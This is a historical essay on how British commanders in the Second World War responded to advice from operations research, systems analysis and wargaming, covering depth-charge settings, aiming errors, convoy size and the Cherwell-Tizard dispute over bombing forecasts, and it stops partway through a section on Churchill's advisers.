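# How Military Planners Treated Counterintuitive Advice from Operations Research and Wargaming

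## Operations research, systems analysis and wargaming, and how commanders can respond to them

Armed forces have taken organised advice from civilian scientists since about 1940, much of it from operations research and systems analysis. Officers also learn from wargames. *Operations research* (OR), which the British call operational research, is the scientific study of military operations, usually from records of past actions, to improve the use of existing forces. *Systems analysis* compares future forces or weapons by their modelled cost and effectiveness. A *wargame* is a model of conflict in which people make the decisions and rules or umpires settle the results. All three have at times led to recommendations that contradicted what experienced officers believed, and the officers then had to decide how to respond.

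### Who studied what, and for whom

OR began with radar experiments in 1936, when a few RAF officers and one scientist started testing how fighters could use radar to meet incoming bombers, according to the official British history, the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). When war came, researchers from the radar station at Bawdsey joined Fighter Command's headquarters. In 1941 Coastal Command and Bomber Command each gained an Operational Research Section (ORS), a team of civilian scientists at the command's headquarters. By March 1945 the RAF had 200 scientific officers on this work.

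Operations research sections worked from operational paperwork such as signals, track charts, combat reports and weather records. *The Origins of OR*, a guide from INFORMS, the American professional society for the field, describes much of the work as simply data gathering and basic statistics. The sections typically proposed that the commander use the same aircraft, crews or equipment differently. The head of a section reported to the commander-in-chief and could see him whenever necessary, but ranked below the heads of the staff branches he advised.

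Systems analysis grew out of this work in the late 1940s at RAND, a research organisation in California. Its client was the US Air Force, which by RAND's own account gave the analysts wide access to its plans and intelligence. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955), the RAND economist Charles Hitch explained the change using the wartime question of which formation bombers should fly over Germany. The aircraft, targets, bombs and enemy defences were all given, so an analyst had two, four or at most sixteen cases to compare. The criterion was obviously to lose as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction. An analyst planning an air force ten years ahead can take almost nothing as given. Ten variables with four possible values each make 4^10 combinations, more than a million. Analysts have to leave most of this out, and Hitch admitted that they choose what to omit "for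 the most part by sheer judgment".

One of Hitch's examples concerns Air Force interceptors, which carried enough armament for an estimated 50 per cent chance of killing a bomber they had intercepted. That was far better than anything in the Second World War and satisfied most experienced officers. RAND's analysts costed the whole defence system and found that getting an interceptor into firing position was so expensive that even lavish armament would hardly change the total. More armament would raise the kill probability by nearly half, while the extra weight would reduce performance by about 5 per cent. The Air Force changed its doctrine only after seeing the analysis.

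*Systems Analysis* (Quade, 1972), another RAND account, centred the method on an explicit model used to predict what each choice would cost and achieve. Quade also thought that OR and systems analysis had by then become the same thing. CNA's *What Would You Say You Do Here* (2026), a primer from the US Navy's analysis centre, still distinguishes them, with OR suited to problems that have clear, measurable objectives and systems analysis to those that don't. The difference matters a good deal when judging the advice afterwards. A commander can often test a change of tactics in the next few months of operations, but a recommendation about the bomber force of 1965 may never be tested because the war it was meant for may never happen.

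Wargames are much older than operations research. *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) traces the modern form to Baron von Reisswitz, a Prussian official who in 1811 had players give their orders to an umpire. The umpire moved blocks on a model of the terrain, looked up the likely losses in a table and rolled dice for the exact number. Deciding what a move achieves is called *adjudication*. In the 1870s German officers introduced a faster version, free Kriegsspiel, in which combat veterans used their own judgement in place of many of the rules. This worked as long as the umpires had authority, but they tended to favour players who outranked them. Kaiser Wilhelm II's side, for example, always won.

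Modern definitions keep the emphasis on players. NATO's wargaming handbook calls for player decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. Definitions differ on whether to include live exercises. Caffrey counts a live exercise against a thinking opponent as a wargame, but Peter Perla's standard definition, which the hobby society Wargame Developments reproduces, excludes actual forces. The narrower definition is more convenient here.

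A wargame starts with a scenario, rules and particular players, and produces a story of decisions and consequences. Hitch thought such results were very hard to interpret, because different players play differently and analysts usually cannot rerun the game with one assumption changed. Wargames also blur the line between advisers and the people they advise. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, describes a team of uniformed leaders, government scientists and a contractor's staff. Officers may also be the players, in which case they learn the surprising lesson by losing the game rather than from a scientist's report.

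### Blackett's 1941 paper

The physicist Patrick Blackett became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command in March 1941 and later that year wrote a short note, "Scientists at the Operational Level", which the Air Ministry's history reprints. In it he proposed that scientists work in or near the operations room, because the records were too secret to send elsewhere. They would take a set of records, such as six months of air attacks on U-boats, explain the results numerically from the known performance of the weapons, and then consider whether different tactics would do better. Blackett thought that even just collecting the data was very important, since operational staffs were often unaware of what they were achieving.

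The scientist's particular contribution was a grasp of chance. Blackett gave an example. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but in operations A has had two successes and B four. Is B better? Blackett pointed to the Poisson distribution, by which, if the average number of hits in a given time is m, the probability of exactly x hits is

P(x) = e^(−m) · m^x / x!

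and left the sum to the reader. It is a short one. Suppose both weapons had equal opportunities and the department is right. Each success then has a probability of 0.6 of belonging to A, and A will have two or fewer of the six about 18 per cent of the time. If the weapons are equally good, the figure is 34 per cent. So a record that looks like two to one in favour of B is weak evidence against the department.

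None of this gave scientists the authority to command. A Reviews in History review of *Rational Action*, William Thomas's 2015 book on these disciplines, reports Blackett's view that military personnel ultimately defined what counted as a more rational decision. In CASTAC's *Negotiating Expertise*, Thomas quotes a 1953 lecture in which Blackett rejected the picture of "the bright scientist suddenly intervening and telling the experts what to do", where "the experts" are the officers.

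Harold Larnder, who led Coastal Command's section in 1943, compared it to a court jester, who could say things to the king that would be treason from anyone else. He also told the scientists to consult serving officers before drafting anything, reasoning that officers knew things scientists did not.

### Surprise, cost and remit

A *counterintuitive recommendation* is advice that contradicts what its recipients believed, from experience or doctrine, before they saw the analysis. Whether advice is counterintuitive therefore depends on who receives it. Hitch was sure that some Air Force officers had worked out the interceptor problem themselves, and for them the advice was not counterintuitive.

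Suppose a garrison moves its supplies by truck through ambush country, and its officers believe the trucks should go as fast as they can. An analyst reads six months of logs and recommends driving slowly, because breakdowns at speed have stranded more loads than ambushes have destroyed. This advice is counterintuitive because it contradicts what the officers believe. Advice to dismiss a popular transport officer whom everyone knows to be incompetent would be unwelcome but not surprising. Advice to armour every truck would be costly, and the officers might agree with it but lack the money. A proposal to negotiate a truce with the ambushers would be outside the analyst's remit, whatever its merits.

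Real advice often fits several of these descriptions at once, so it is hard to tell why a commander refused it. A commander who rejects advice to have drivers slow down may not believe the statistics, or may dread explaining the order to the drivers.

Hitch had a purer example from game theory, the mathematics of conflict. A planner who has already placed his air defences as well as he can receives more and must decide where to put them. The mathematics showed that they should mainly strengthen targets that already had some, although Hitch's intuition, like most people's, was to protect places that had none. The reason is easy to follow once someone explains it. Strengthening the defence has the same effect as weakening the attacker, and a weaker attacker has to concentrate on the most valuable targets, which are the ones already defended.

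Accounts differ on how often analysts produced surprises like this. Blackett wrote in 1941 that the scientist "very often" finds the common-sense view to be correct, and can then back it with numbers. RAND's *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, in a passage on the blog Isegoria, states that even allowing for exaggeration, wartime analysts often made suggestions that were quite different from practice and demonstrably better. Both accounts can be true, since Blackett was describing the daily work and the RAND passage was explaining a success that had already become famous.

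### The four responses

A commander can follow the advice (*adoption*), follow part of it (*partial adoption*), postpone the decision (*deferral*) or reject the advice (*refusal*). The garrison might slow all its trucks, slow them on only one road, wait for another month of logs, or carry on as before.

A commander's response to advice should be judged by what the commander did, not by how polite the reply was. Deferral is harder to classify. Hitch recommended a form of it in which planners develop several types of aircraft and choose which to buy in quantity when the future is clearer, since insurance is cheap at the development stage. During a campaign, though, postponing a decision can amount to a refusal because the chance to act on the advice passes.

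Some cases fit none of the four. CNA warns that an option is rarely best on every criterion, so honest recommendations usually take the form "choose X if you want this, and Y if you want that." A commander who chooses Y has not rejected such advice. In other cases, there was no advice to reject because nobody asked for it. Coastal Command's staff decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge at a meeting with no ORS member present. The Air Ministry's history describes the decision as almost certainly a mistake.

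### Sound decisions and good outcomes

A decision is sound if it was the best choice given what the commander knew or could have found out in time. Chance can make a sound decision turn out badly or a poor one turn out well. Nobody observes the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened under the other decision, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was sound.

Suppose a piece of advice raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent if it is correct and changes nothing if it is mistaken. If a commander follows it and succeeds, that success was 1.2 times as likely with correct advice as with mistaken advice (0.6 divided by 0.5), so it should change anyone's opinion of the advice very little. Even when the advice is correct, 40 per cent of commanders who follow it will fail and half of those who ignore it will succeed.

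Hitch told a story about elections that shows how little one can learn from a single result. On election night in 1952, experts suppressed a UNIVAC computer's forecast because it looked wrong, but the forecast was right. In 1954 the computer was "grotesquely wrong" and the experts did tolerably well, so anyone who had learned from 1952 to trust the computer over the experts would have been misled.

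A commander can reasonably reject advice even if events later support it. The model behind the advice may rest on too many guesses. Hitch calculated that if an analyst makes ten best guesses, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about half of one per cent. The analyst may also have optimised for the wrong thing. In *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis*, Quade also lists the analyst's bias and factors that are hard to measure as problems.

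Officers often had the last of these in mind. Air Marshal Sir John Slessor valued OR highly but insisted that "strategy by slide rule" could not replace a commander's knowledge of how men react to fear and fatigue. In the 1880s, General William T. Sherman rejected an American major's proposal for an official wargame because the game treated soldiers as blocks of wood. Caffrey, an advocate of wargaming, concedes the point because the game's units fought to the last man, unlike real ones.

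Hitch gave a good reply to the objection that a model is uncertain. Uncertainty about the enemy and confusion about objectives are part of the problem, so an officer who relies on intuition faces them too. The model's uncertainty alone is therefore a weak reason to reject the advice, but it becomes a strong one when the officer can name something the analyst left out that would change the answer.

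### What survives in the record

The main weakness of the historical evidence is a *selection effect*, meaning that the cases observed differ systematically from those not observed, as when engineers can count bullet holes only in the bombers that return. Most of the stories people still tell are ones in which the analyst turned out to be right. People have little reason to retell cases where the advice confirmed common sense, and when a commander adopted advice and regretted it, neither the commander nor the analyst has much reason to write about it.

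Refused advice may be forgotten. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* recounts how a naval reserve officer named Appleyard analysed convoy defence mathematically. The Admiralty printed his analysis in 1918 but ignored it, and it stayed in the Admiralty's vaults until after the Second World War. An unknown number of worse analyses may remain unread because no one has had a reason to look for them.

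The sections' own paperwork is biased in a different way. Larnder noted in a 1943 memorandum that much advice was given orally or as a minute on a file, and never became a report. Reports needed a covering letter from the Air Staff to leave Coastal Command, except by special permission, and Larnder counted it a failure if the letter did not support the findings. If an investigation showed both the best way to use some equipment and that the command had been using it badly, the scientists were to rewrite the version sent outside so that no reader could infer the misuse. Reports in other departments' files will therefore make relations between the scientists and the command look smoother than they were.

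Popular books tend to side with the scientists against the military. The *Washington Post* praised Budiansky's *Blackett's War* for describing a struggle between "hidebound military traditionalists" and the "clever civilians who saved them". Thomas objects equally to this genre and to its opposite, in which credulous leaders trust science too much. In both, the writer starts from a failure and selects the episodes that explain it.

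The sources therefore need different handling. A dated minute, written before anyone knew the outcome, is the best evidence of what a commander heard and decided, but a poor guide to motive, since officers knew that others would read the file. Official histories are good for dates and organisation. But the Air Ministry's history, according to its preface, relies mainly on accounts the sections wrote about themselves after the war, so its praise for a section may be that section's own opinion. Testimony from those who received the advice deserves extra weight. For example, in a despatch in The Gazette, a head of Fighter Command credits the scientists at his headquarters with many improvements in the use of radar information, although commanders would not normally use an official despatch to complain.

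Memoirs are sometimes the only source for spoken advice. They can establish what an analyst remembered recommending, but papers from the time are needed to confirm what the commander did about it and, above all, why. Accounts of Bomber Command, for example, conflict. The official history says that its commander, Sir Arthur Harris, drew heavily on his scientists, whose chief was Basil Dickins. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked in Dickins's section as a young man, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Dickins never told Harris anything Harris did not want to hear. Dyson was speaking decades later and was rarely, if ever, present when the two men met, while the official history relied mainly on the sections' own accounts. The papers Dickins sent to Harris are better evidence than either.

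## Attacking submarines and sizing convoys: recommendations drawn from operational statistics

In 1941 Coastal Command's aircraft were finding U-boats, the German submarines that attacked Britain's merchant shipping, but almost never sinking them. The aircraft's main weapon was the depth charge, an explosive canister set to detonate at a chosen depth. An aircraft dropped several in a line, called a stick. A charge was almost certain to sink any U-boat within its *lethal radius*, only about 15 to 20 feet for the standard 250-pound charge.

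The physicist E. J. Williams, who worked in the command's ORS, reviewed the results of attacks up to August 1941. According to the Air Ministry's account of his study, about 1 per cent of the attacks had definitely sunk the U-boat, about 2.5 per cent had probably sunk it, and another 15 per cent had damaged it.

### The depth setting

Crews had been setting their depth charges to explode at 100 to 150 feet, based on a calculation of how deep a U-boat would be when they attacked. A U-boat that saw an aircraft coming would dive, and the attack came an average of 50 seconds after it disappeared. Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), a popular account, adds that the boat descended at about 2 feet per second, which puts it at 100 feet when the charges arrived.

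But the boat was also moving horizontally. At 6 knots, which a submerged U-boat could keep up for hours, it would cover about 500 feet in those 50 seconds, in a direction the aircrew could not see. Charges with a lethal radius of 20 feet would nearly always miss it, even if the crew had guessed its depth correctly.

Williams concentrated instead on the boats that had been slow to dive. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. The attacking crew knew where these boats were, but the charges exploded far below them. Williams estimated that such a boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for longer. He recommended setting the charges to explode at a shallower depth and, according to the naval analyst Brian McCue's review of Budiansky's book, dropping them in a tighter pattern.

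The effect on expected kills is easy to work out. Take 100 attacks, 40 of them on boats at or near the surface and 60 on boats that have gone deep. A single setting can serve only one of the two groups, so

kills with a deep setting = 60 × d

kills with a shallow setting = 40 × s

where d and s are the chances of a kill when the charges explode at the right depth for that group. Suppose d is 2 per cent, and take Williams's factor of ten to mean that s is 20 per cent. The deep setting then yields 1.2 kills and the shallow one 8. The shallow setting wins whenever s is more than one and a half times d, so the advice would have been right even if Williams's factor of ten was badly out.

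Parts of this advice were already familiar. A paper of December 1939 had pointed out that many U-boats were near the surface when attacked and that attacks on those long submerged would achieve little. Coastal Command's Air Staff also knew that surfaced boats mattered most, but they had not applied this to the depth-charge setting, where the advice contradicted their practice.

Naval Gazing writes that the command "quickly changed" the setting to 25 feet, but the official history contradicts this. The existing detonators could not fire at less than 100 feet, and a pistol (the pressure-operated firing device) that worked at 25 feet did not appear until July 1942, nearly a year after the last of the attacks Williams studied. The Air Staff was also persuaded only gradually, after a long process of presenting evidence, according to Timothy Walton, an independent scholar who has written on Coastal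 Command's scientists.

The ORS also wanted a more powerful explosive. A depth charge's lethal volume grows with the cube of its lethal radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius would raise the chance of a kill by about 75 per cent (1.2³ is 1.73). The command could not make this change on its own, because the Admiralty allocated explosives for the war at sea and gave torpedoes priority. Depth charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive, arrived in April 1942.

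The effect of the new depth setting alone is uncertain. Naval Gazing attributes a sevenfold rise in the kill rate to the setting and a rule against attacking boats that had been out of sight for more than 30 seconds. The official history gives a rise in the kill rate from 2 or 3 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944, but by then the command had also changed its explosive, aiming and spacing. The history also calls air attacks at the end of 1942 disappointing "in spite of improved depth-setting". The new setting corrected an error that had made success nearly impossible, but other errors remained.

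### Where the charges actually fell

The Air Staff wanted a bigger bomb, while Coastal Command's Operational Research Section (ORS) wanted a larger number of small charges. But most of the improvement in attacks on submarines came from measuring how badly crews were aiming.

Crews believed that they usually dropped their charges within 20 yards of the target along the line of flight and within 10 yards to either side, and the Air Staff thought this reasonable. The ORS checked this belief against photographs taken during attacks, many of them with a camera and mirror that looked backwards at the explosions. The errors were 50 to 60 yards along the line of flight and about half that sideways, worse than even the scientists had estimated. Photographs were scarce, and in the summer of 1943 only about a quarter of attacks produced one that could be measured accurately. Attacks with no U-boat in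 view could not be used to measure the error, so the sample favoured attacks on visible boats, which were the ones the command now most wanted to hit.

When the analysts plotted the middle of every stick of depth charges on one diagram, the points clustered about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower. Crews were missing in front because they were following instructions to aim ahead, to allow for the U-boat's movement while the charges fell. Walton reports that kills rose by 50 per cent after the command dropped the instruction. Further measurements then showed a different bias, a tendency to overshoot, which was worst in Liberators and Catalinas because their pilots could not see the U-boat at release.

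The size of the errors also affected how far apart the charges should be. At the existing spacing of 36 feet, a stick of six charges stretches 180 feet, or 90 feet either side of its middle. That suits a crew whose errors are 20 yards. If the error is 55 yards, or 165 feet, the whole stick lands to one side of the aiming point. At a spacing of 100 feet, the same six charges reach 250 feet either way. The wider stick leaves gaps in which a U-boat might survive, but it is much more likely to straddle the boat.

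The ORS calculated that increasing the spacing between depth charges from 36 to 100 feet would raise the proportion of attacks that killed a submarine from 19 to 26 per cent. Coastal Command accepted the recommendation in March 1943 and issued the scientists' report as a tactical memorandum. Williams had advised a tighter pattern in 1941, but the section reversed this advice once it had measurements of where the charges fell.

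### White aircraft and a misjudged bombsight

A crew could attack a surfaced U-boat only if the boat's lookouts had not seen the aircraft in time to dive. The ORS found that in nearly 40 per cent of sightings up to May 1941 the U-boat was already diving when the crew first saw it, and in another 20 per cent only the periscope was showing. So at least 60 per cent of these boats had seen the aircraft first, and nobody could count the boats that had dived before the crew saw them.

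Many of the aircraft were black underneath, a standard RAF finish meant to make them harder to see in searchlights. Over the Atlantic, a lookout usually saw an aircraft against bright cloud, with its underside lit only by reflection from the sea, which was about one-twentieth as strong as the light from the sky. Even a perfectly white underside would therefore look dark, and black made the contrast as strong as possible. By the end of 1941 Coastal Command had painted its anti-submarine aircraft white underneath and on the sides, keeping black for those likely to encounter searchlights.

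No. 15 Group, one of the command's own formations, wanted lighter paint before the scientists did, although the idea is often described as theirs. In the spring of 1941 the group asked permission to paint the undersides of its Wellingtons and Whitleys light blue. The ORS encouraged the experiments and supplied the reasoning. According to Walton, the white paint increased the rate at which aircrews caught U-boats on the surface by 20 per cent, although worse training among U-boat crews may account for some of the increase.

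The scientists did less well with bombsights. They took up an unofficial low-level sight, wrote instructions for it and promoted it at air stations. It failed, mainly because it worked only at one preset height and was too sensitive to errors in that height. In 1941 they had been "somewhat pessimistic" about another design, which measured how fast the target appeared to move across the field of view. It became the Mark III, which entered service in mid-1943 and was the only successful visual sight for low-level bombing.

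Walton describes the Air Staff as sceptical of the Mark II low-level sight because aircraft already bombed from so low. Crews eventually sank more U-boats by eye than with any sight. They may have made more attacks by eye, so the count doesn't show that aiming by eye was more accurate, but the officers' doubts were at least reasonable.

### How large a convoy should be

Blackett moved to the Admiralty in January 1942 to direct naval operational research. A convoy is a group of merchant ships escorted by warships. The Admiralty held that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones, so it preferred about 40 merchant ships and forbade more than 60. Its rule of thumb was to provide three escorts plus one for every ten merchant ships.

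Blackett's task was to measure how much the escorts and aircraft helped. Nobody had asked him about convoy size, which he came to while looking for a quick way to reduce losses after the bad autumn of 1942. He later wrote, in an account quoted by Weapons and Warfare, that he had noticed the escort rule did not fit the belief behind it. Three convoys of 20 ships would have five escorts each, or 15 in total, yet the rule required only nine for a single convoy of 60.

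Blackett's group then divided the convoys of the previous two years into those with fewer than 40 ships and those with more. The smaller convoys averaged 32 ships and had lost 2.5 per cent of them, while the larger ones averaged 54 and had lost 1.1 per cent. That is about 0.8 ships per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so on average the larger convoys had not lost more ships even in absolute numbers.

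American naval analysts found much the same. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of their report on anti-submarine warfare, covers 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed the western Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost an average of 0.9 ships, while those of 30 to 49 and those of 50 to 69 lost an average of 1.0, so a ship in the largest group ran about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest. The analysts warned that there were too few losses for the results to be unquestionably statistically significant. The Strategist's *Graph of the week*, using Atlantic figures for 1941 and 1942, reports a correlation of only 13 per cent between convoy size and sinkings.

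The pattern does not extend to very small convoys. When American submarines attacked Japanese shipping, they sank an average of 0.23 ships when the target was a lone ship and 1.07 when it was a convoy of ten. Losses level off only when a submarine has more targets than it can handle, a point the American analysts put at around 15 to 20 ships.

### The reasoning, with numbers

Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist, and a correlation can mislead. His group spent several weeks looking for an explanation, partly in what captured U-boat crews had told their interrogators. They broke a ship's risk into three parts: the chance that a U-boat sights the convoy, the chance that it then gets through the escorts, and the chance that it sinks this particular ship once inside. In symbols, with N ships in the convoy,

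risk to one ship = P(sighted) × P(gets through) × (ships sunk per penetration ÷ N)

The first term was nearly the same for large and small convoys. A U-boat that got through also sank the same number of ships in either, because both offered more targets than it could attack. The middle term depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's perimeter. This favored large convoys, because the area that ships fill grows with the square of the radius, while the perimeter that escorts guard grows only in proportion to the radius. According to McCue's review, another analyst supplied this geometric explanation after Blackett had reached his conclusion from the statistics.

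Suppose 20 ships fill a circle one mile in radius, and compare four such convoys with a single convoy of 80.

| | Each of four small convoys | One large convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant ships | 20 | 80 |
| Radius | 1 mile | 2 miles |
| Area | 3.1 square miles | 12.6 square miles |
| Perimeter | 6.3 miles | 12.6 miles |
| Escorts | 5 | 20 |
| Perimeter per escort | 1.26 miles | 0.63 miles |

Suppose that a U-boat has a 40 per cent chance of sighting any convoy and a 50 per cent chance of getting through the thinner screen, and that it sinks two ships each time it gets through. Each small convoy loses 0.4 ships on average, so the four together lose 1.6 of their 80. If doubling the density of escorts halves the chance of getting through, the large convoy loses 0.2 ships on average. The navy could take ten of its escorts away for other work, reducing the density to that of the small convoys,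 and still lose only 0.4 ships.

A large convoy is somewhat easier to find than a small one, mainly because some ship in it is usually making smoke. The American analysts estimated that sighting range grew roughly with the cube root of the number of ships. By that estimate, a convoy four times as large would be visible from 1.6 times as far away, but replacing four convoys with one would still cut total sightings by 60 per cent.

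The American figures do not fully match the theory. The convoys in that sample had between six and seven escorts whatever their size, so the largest had much thinner screens, and U-boats should have got through more often. But sinkings per convoy hardly rose with convoy size. Either something else was protecting the large convoys or the sample was too small to show the difference.

### The Admiralty's decision

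The old limit on convoy size had sensible reasons behind it, besides the fear of risking too many ships together. Merchant ships in convoy kept radio silence and passed visual signals from ship to ship, which worked badly in a large formation. Large convoys were also hard to turn, and they crowded the ports. If a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port, and larger convoys lengthen the time in port to 20, each round takes 30 days instead of 25 and the ship delivers about a sixth less cargo. Larger convoys are worth that loss only while submarines are sinking many ships.

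Before recommending larger convoys, Blackett asked himself what size of convoy he would want his children to sail in if they had to cross to America. The question was a way to check whether he believed his own figures enough to risk something on them. The Admiralty issued new orders in the spring of 1943 after what he called "some weeks of earnest argument", and convoys of up to a hundred ships later crossed the Atlantic.

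McCue writes that convoy losses fell dramatically after the change to larger convoys. But escorts, radar and air cover were all improving in the same months, so the fall does not show how much the larger convoys helped. The figures from before the change are better evidence of that.

David Waters, the former Naval Staff historian who wrote *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, thought the discovery that large convoys were safer came embarrassingly late. The Admiralty believed otherwise in 1942, but naval commanders in the age of sail had known it, and records printed in 1918 showed the same result. Atlantic convoys that year averaged 15 ships and Mediterranean ones 7.5, and the Mediterranean loss rate was exactly double. Waters found these records in the Admiralty building where he understood Blackett's team had worked. He reckoned that they would have settled the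 matter in hours, a year sooner than it was.

The case for large convoys also depended on how the enemy attacked. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, point out that German commanders preferred to slip inside a convoy and attack individual ships. If they had stayed outside the screen and fired long-range torpedoes into the mass, a convoy four times as large would have looked twice as dense from the side, and each torpedo would have been twice as likely to hit something. The escorts' perimeter would hardly have mattered. The Admiralty had worried about this tactic as early as September 1940.

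Lloyd and colleagues simulated a simultaneous attack on convoy SC107, which had lost 15 ships to 14 U-boats in November 1942. In the simulation, 16 U-boats fired a single salvo each and sank 29 ships, or 1.8 per boat against the actual 1.1. The model assumes that the U-boats could form up undetected and fire together, which they never tried in practice. But under those tactics, the old belief that large convoys were more dangerous could have been correct, and nobody could have learned this from Blackett's two years of records.

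### Why commanders could act on this advice

All of these recommendations concerned air attacks on U-boats or convoy crossings of the Atlantic, which happened often enough for scientists to count the results. Next month's operations would resemble last month's unless the Germans changed their methods. Most of the recommended changes were also easy to undo. A crew could go back to the old spacing on its next flight, and the Admiralty could shrink the next convoy.

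Quick feedback mattered less than one might expect, at least where the gain was modest. Using kills alone, the command would have needed roughly 550 attacks at each spacing to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that 100-foot spacing had raised the success rate from 19 to 26 per cent. Photographs made the advice credible sooner. Every properly photographed attack gave a measurement of the aiming error, whether or not the U-boat sank, and officers could see for themselves where the charges had landed.

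Adoption also depended on who had to agree. Coastal Command could change its own paint, aiming instructions and spacing. The shallow setting had to wait for a new pistol, and Torpex had to wait for the Admiralty's priorities, although nobody had shown that the scientists were wrong about either. None of these changes took resources that a rival badly wanted. In his work on convoys, however, Blackett also argued for giving them more long-range bombers, which others wanted for bombing Germany. According to MacKay (2023) in *Slide-Rule Strategy*, that argument "immediately became bogged down in politics" when it reached a Cabinet committee in February 1943.

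## Dividing bombers between Germany and the Atlantic: recommendations drawn from forecasts

The Cabinet committee that heard Blackett's argument in February 1943 had too few long-range aircraft to meet every demand. A four-engined bomber such as the American-built Liberator could bomb German cities, protect convoys far out in the Atlantic, or hunt U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay between their French bases and the ocean. Some officers also wanted to bomb the bases, but Harris told the committee that 10,000 tons of bombs on Lorient and St-Nazaire had made no appreciable difference to U-boat operations. McCue's review of Budiansky's book reports that Blackett's statistics showed the same.

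*Closing the Mid-Atlantic Air Gap* describes a "Battle of the Air" between Coastal Command and the Admiralty on one side and the Air Ministry, Bomber Command and Churchill on the other. Past records could not settle this dispute, as they had settled the spacing of depth charges, because each side was promising what a larger force would achieve later. In a wartime *Note by Bruce*, Stanley Bruce, Australia's representative in the War Cabinet, asked how many bombing sorties Britain would give up by putting the sea routes first, if the plan was to fly 1,500 a week against Germany, rising to 2,500. Bruce guessed that the reduction would not be serious, but wanted the facts before anyone set policy.

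### One aircraft over a convoy

Blackett had made the question manageable by asking, in words MacKay quotes, what one Liberator could achieve in the Battle of the Atlantic. Coastal Command's ORS worked out an answer from days when U-boat packs had threatened convoys. According to the Air Ministry's history, convoys lost 75 ships on 43 such days without air cover, and 24 ships on 38 days with air cover against packs of similar size.

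Without air cover, the convoys lost 1.74 ships a day. At that rate they would have lost 66 ships over the 38 covered days, so aircraft had saved about 42 (the section's figure was 43). An aircraft on this work lasted 40 sorties on average. The section also counted the ships saved by sinking U-boats, and estimated that each aircraft saved 16 ships in its lifetime.

This comparison may be biased because air cover was not assigned at random. Convoys mostly lacked it far from land, where U-boats had good reason to gather. Sinkings also come in clusters, so these 81 days are weaker evidence than 99 sunken ships might suggest. But the packs were about the same size on days with and without air cover, and the loss rates differed almost threefold. Bias may explain some of that difference, but probably not most of it.

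The records also showed that aircraft that had failed to find their convoys still made a considerable number of U-boat sightings, so most of the pack had to be more than 20 miles from the convoy. The ORS therefore gave crews the counterintuitive advice to fly to the convoy to fix their position, then leave it and search the sea some distance away. This contradicted American doctrine, which called for continuous close support. A later comparison found that Coastal Command's patrols produced 40 per cent more attacks than close escort and left the convoy just as safe.

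### One aircraft over Germany

The best-known forecast for bombing also estimated what one aircraft would achieve in its lifetime. It came from Lord Cherwell (formerly Frederick Lindemann), a physicist and Churchill's personal scientific adviser. In a minute to Churchill of 30 March 1942, Cherwell reckoned that a new bomber would fly about 14 sorties and drop 3 tons of bombs on each, or about 40 tons in all. Raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns had shown that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. Each bomber would therefore make 4,000 to 8,000 Germans homeless.

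Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs fell on Germany's 58 towns of more than 100,000 people, most of the 22 million inhabitants would lose their homes. Cherwell saw "little doubt" that this would break the people's spirit.

According to the forecasts, one aircraft might save 16 merchant ships or make several thousand Germans homeless. No calculation could convert one result into the other, so comparing them required a judgement about how each would affect the war.

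Sir Henry Tizard, the scientist who had chaired the Air Ministry's pre-war committee on air defence, disputed Cherwell's inputs. He expected about 7,000 bombers rather than 10,000, and thought no more than a quarter of the bombs would hit their targets. The calculation below applies both corrections to Cherwell's sum.

| | Cherwell | With Tizard's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
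| Tons dropped per bomber | 40 | 40 |
| Share landing on the towns | 50% | 25% |
| Tons landing on the towns | 200,000 | 70,000 |
| People made homeless | 20–40 million | 7–14 million |

The novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow, whom Wilkie quotes in *Massacre by miscalculation*, recalled that Tizard found Cherwell's estimate five times too high and that Blackett independently found it six times too high. The corrections in the table account for a factor of only about three. Snow misremembered some details, describing a plan to destroy half the houses in every town of more than 50,000 people, which is not what Cherwell had written.

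Cherwell wrote to Tizard on 22 April 1942 that bombing would be catastrophic for Germany even on Tizard's low figures. This was a fair reply, since seven million homeless people would certainly have been a catastrophe. The forecast's claim about morale was weaker. Cherwell relied on signs of strain in Hull, where bombing had demolished a tenth of the houses. But the scientists J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, who had surveyed Hull and Birmingham, reported on 8 April that they had found no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on health in either town.

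After the war, the British bombing survey found that the estimate was ten times too high, according to a passage in Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard* that draws on Snow. The passage gives neither a date nor a count of houses. Both matter because Cherwell's forecast ran only to mid-1943, and the heaviest bombing came later. The prediction about morale was more clearly wrong, since Germany fought on until enemy armies overran it, even though bombers eventually wrecked many of these towns.

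### Why the government sided with Cherwell

Cherwell had the easiest access to the prime minister. His staff's analyses reached Churchill as personal minutes, often with a draft order ready to sign, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024). But Churchill also heard opposing views. Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, a defence of Cherwell, points out that Cherwell himself had brought several of the critics to Churchill's attention.

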